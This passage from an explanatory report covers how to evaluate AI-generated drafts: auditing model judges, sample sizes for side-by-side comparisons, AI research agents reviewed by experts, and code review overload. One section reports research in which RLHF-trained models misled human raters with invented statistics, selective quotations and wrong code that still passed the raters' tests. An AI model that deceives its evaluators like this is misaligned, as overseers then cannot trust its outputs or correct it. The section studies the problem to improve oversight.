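Here *n* is the number of audited items, *N* is the total number of items and ρ is the correlation between human and judge scores. If ρ² is 0.4, auditing 100 of 2,000 drafts is worth about 161 human ratings without a judge. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 too poor to use. In Landesberg's test of GPT-5, the correlation with the reference scores was 0.47, so ρ² was only 0.22.

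Arawjo also recommends auditing at least 30 items for each version being compared, and warns against adjusting the judge after looking at them. If a developer rewrites the judge's instructions to fix its mistakes on the audited items, the judge will be more accurate on those items than on the rest, and the correction based on the audit will be too small.

### How many comparisons are enough

Raters can also see both drafts of a reply side by side and choose the better one, which people often find easier than deciding whether a single draft deserves a 6 or a 7. As with a model judge, the drafts need neutral labels and a random order.

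The number of choices needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real preference *p*, at the usual 5% significance level, is

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

| Share of choices that favour one version | Choices needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |

Each choice must be about a different pair of replies. If ten people judged the same 20 pairs, they would produce 200 votes, but the result would depend heavily on which 20 pairs the company had picked. Ties increase the number of pairs needed. With only 50 pairs, a real 60% preference would reach statistical significance about a quarter of the time, so a small review that finds no difference is weak evidence that the loop is harmless.

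### When people approve wrong answers

A good design doesn't help if the raters can't see what is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually means training against a reward model, affects people's ability to catch errors. They recorded both human approval and actual correctness, so their results directly show the two diverging.

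They trained Llama 2 7B to answer two-option questions about long passages and argue for its answers. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another on general chatbot preferences. They also trained DeepSeek-Coder 7B to write programs, rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the human raters, who in a pilot study had mostly checked code with a few simple tests.

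Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. They didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
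|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training on the task-specific judgments barely changed the models' accuracy, but raters then misjudged 58.5% of the reading answers, worse than random guessing and up from 42.9% before the training.

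The trained reading model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations, and contradicted itself less often. The trained coding model's wrong programs were harder to read but could pass every test a rater wrote. Raters spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort doesn't explain why they missed the errors. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead of approval, accuracy rose and people were fooled much less often.

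This is a problem for the audit method, which treats human scores as the truth. If the raters in the complaints example had overrated the final drafts by one point, the real loss would have been 1.2 points instead of 0.2. Wen and colleagues also warn that developers who spot-check a model's output can be misled in the same way.

The models were small and are now several generations old, and training puts more pressure on a model than a few rounds of revision do. A replication with current models is hard to find. The closest newer evidence is Zhou's self-play experiment, but only models judged its answers.

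### Experts, hurried reviewers and lay raters

Time and knowledge make a large difference. The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit, so people could answer them when they weren't rushed.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Each paper's original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agents' paper as they would a conference submission. The scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and the engineering, but found that the experiments were badly chosen and the conclusions didn't follow from them.

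Each agent worked in a refinement loop, with a reviewer that saw only the finished paper. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, but its usual verdict, "Weak Reject", was milder than the authors' verdicts. It found many of the faults the authors found, but listed the serious ones alongside minor ones. The agents responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that opinion too much weight.

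The AI reviewer did notice the poor work, so this case is closer to the teams in which a reviewer's accurate criticism didn't change the answer. Both papers were bad, so the results can't show whether the AI reviewer could have recognised a good one. Nobody graded the earlier drafts, so it isn't clear whether revision helped.

The authors' reviews also had weaknesses. The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They released the reviews and some of the agents' work so that others can check their conclusions. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores describe what agents could do in mid-2026.

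Blind conference review avoids the first problem but is far less thorough. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees assess the same submissions from each year. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. A single acceptance is therefore weak evidence of quality, especially if a developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances. A stronger test would give outside experts enough time to check an agent's paper and a human's paper on the same question, without telling them which is which.

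Lay raters are cheaper than experts, but Narayanan's study of summaries suggests that their ratings may have little relation to experts' judgments. Arawjo adds that some crowdworkers now use AI for their tasks without permission. A company that pays for human ratings could therefore be getting a model's ratings, possibly from the same model that wrote the drafts.

For some questions, though, lay readers are the right judges. Customers can say whether a reply is clear and polite, but they may not know whether it describes the refund rules correctly. The company could ask customers to rate clarity and a staff member to check the facts. It could keep the two scores separate, because a single rating would let a pleasant tone make up for a wrong deadline.

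### When reviewers can't keep up

Formal approval by a person can also become a poor measure of quality when there is too much to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes. By April 2026, the average active developer produced 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

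The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise. This is somewhat reassuring, because a lot of broken code would probably have led to more reversals. After an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to fix a bug than to add a new feature in the same part of the company's code.

But people were checking less of the work:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
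|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer commented on about as many as before but approved roughly twice as many without comment. An approval at the end of the study was therefore weaker evidence of careful checking than one at the start.

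Reversals are also a limited measure of quality, because someone has to notice a fault and decide to undo the change instead of patching it. Code that is insecure or hard to extend may stay in place for years, and fewer careful reviews could mean that fewer people notice the problem. He and colleagues say their results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out harm that appears more slowly. They had no direct ratings of the code, so the study doesn't show whether its quality rose or fell.

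The problem was the total amount of work, and the study does not show that reviewers were especially careless with AI-written code. Pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely to have a human review as others of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and they received about 9% more comments.

The pattern in public code is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use had a human review, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so a few very active contributors may account for it. Among the most heavily automated contributors, the review rate was below 30%.

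When reviewers can't read every change properly, a company can have them examine a random sample in depth. Reviewers with 40 hours a month for 2,000 changes could spend 72 seconds on each, or half an hour on each of 80. If they found serious faults in 8 of the 80, the company could estimate that roughly 3% to 17% of all its changes had such faults. Rushed approvals can't provide that estimate, but sampling wouldn't catch faults in the other 1,920 changes. High-risk changes, such as those that affect payments or security, would need a separate review.
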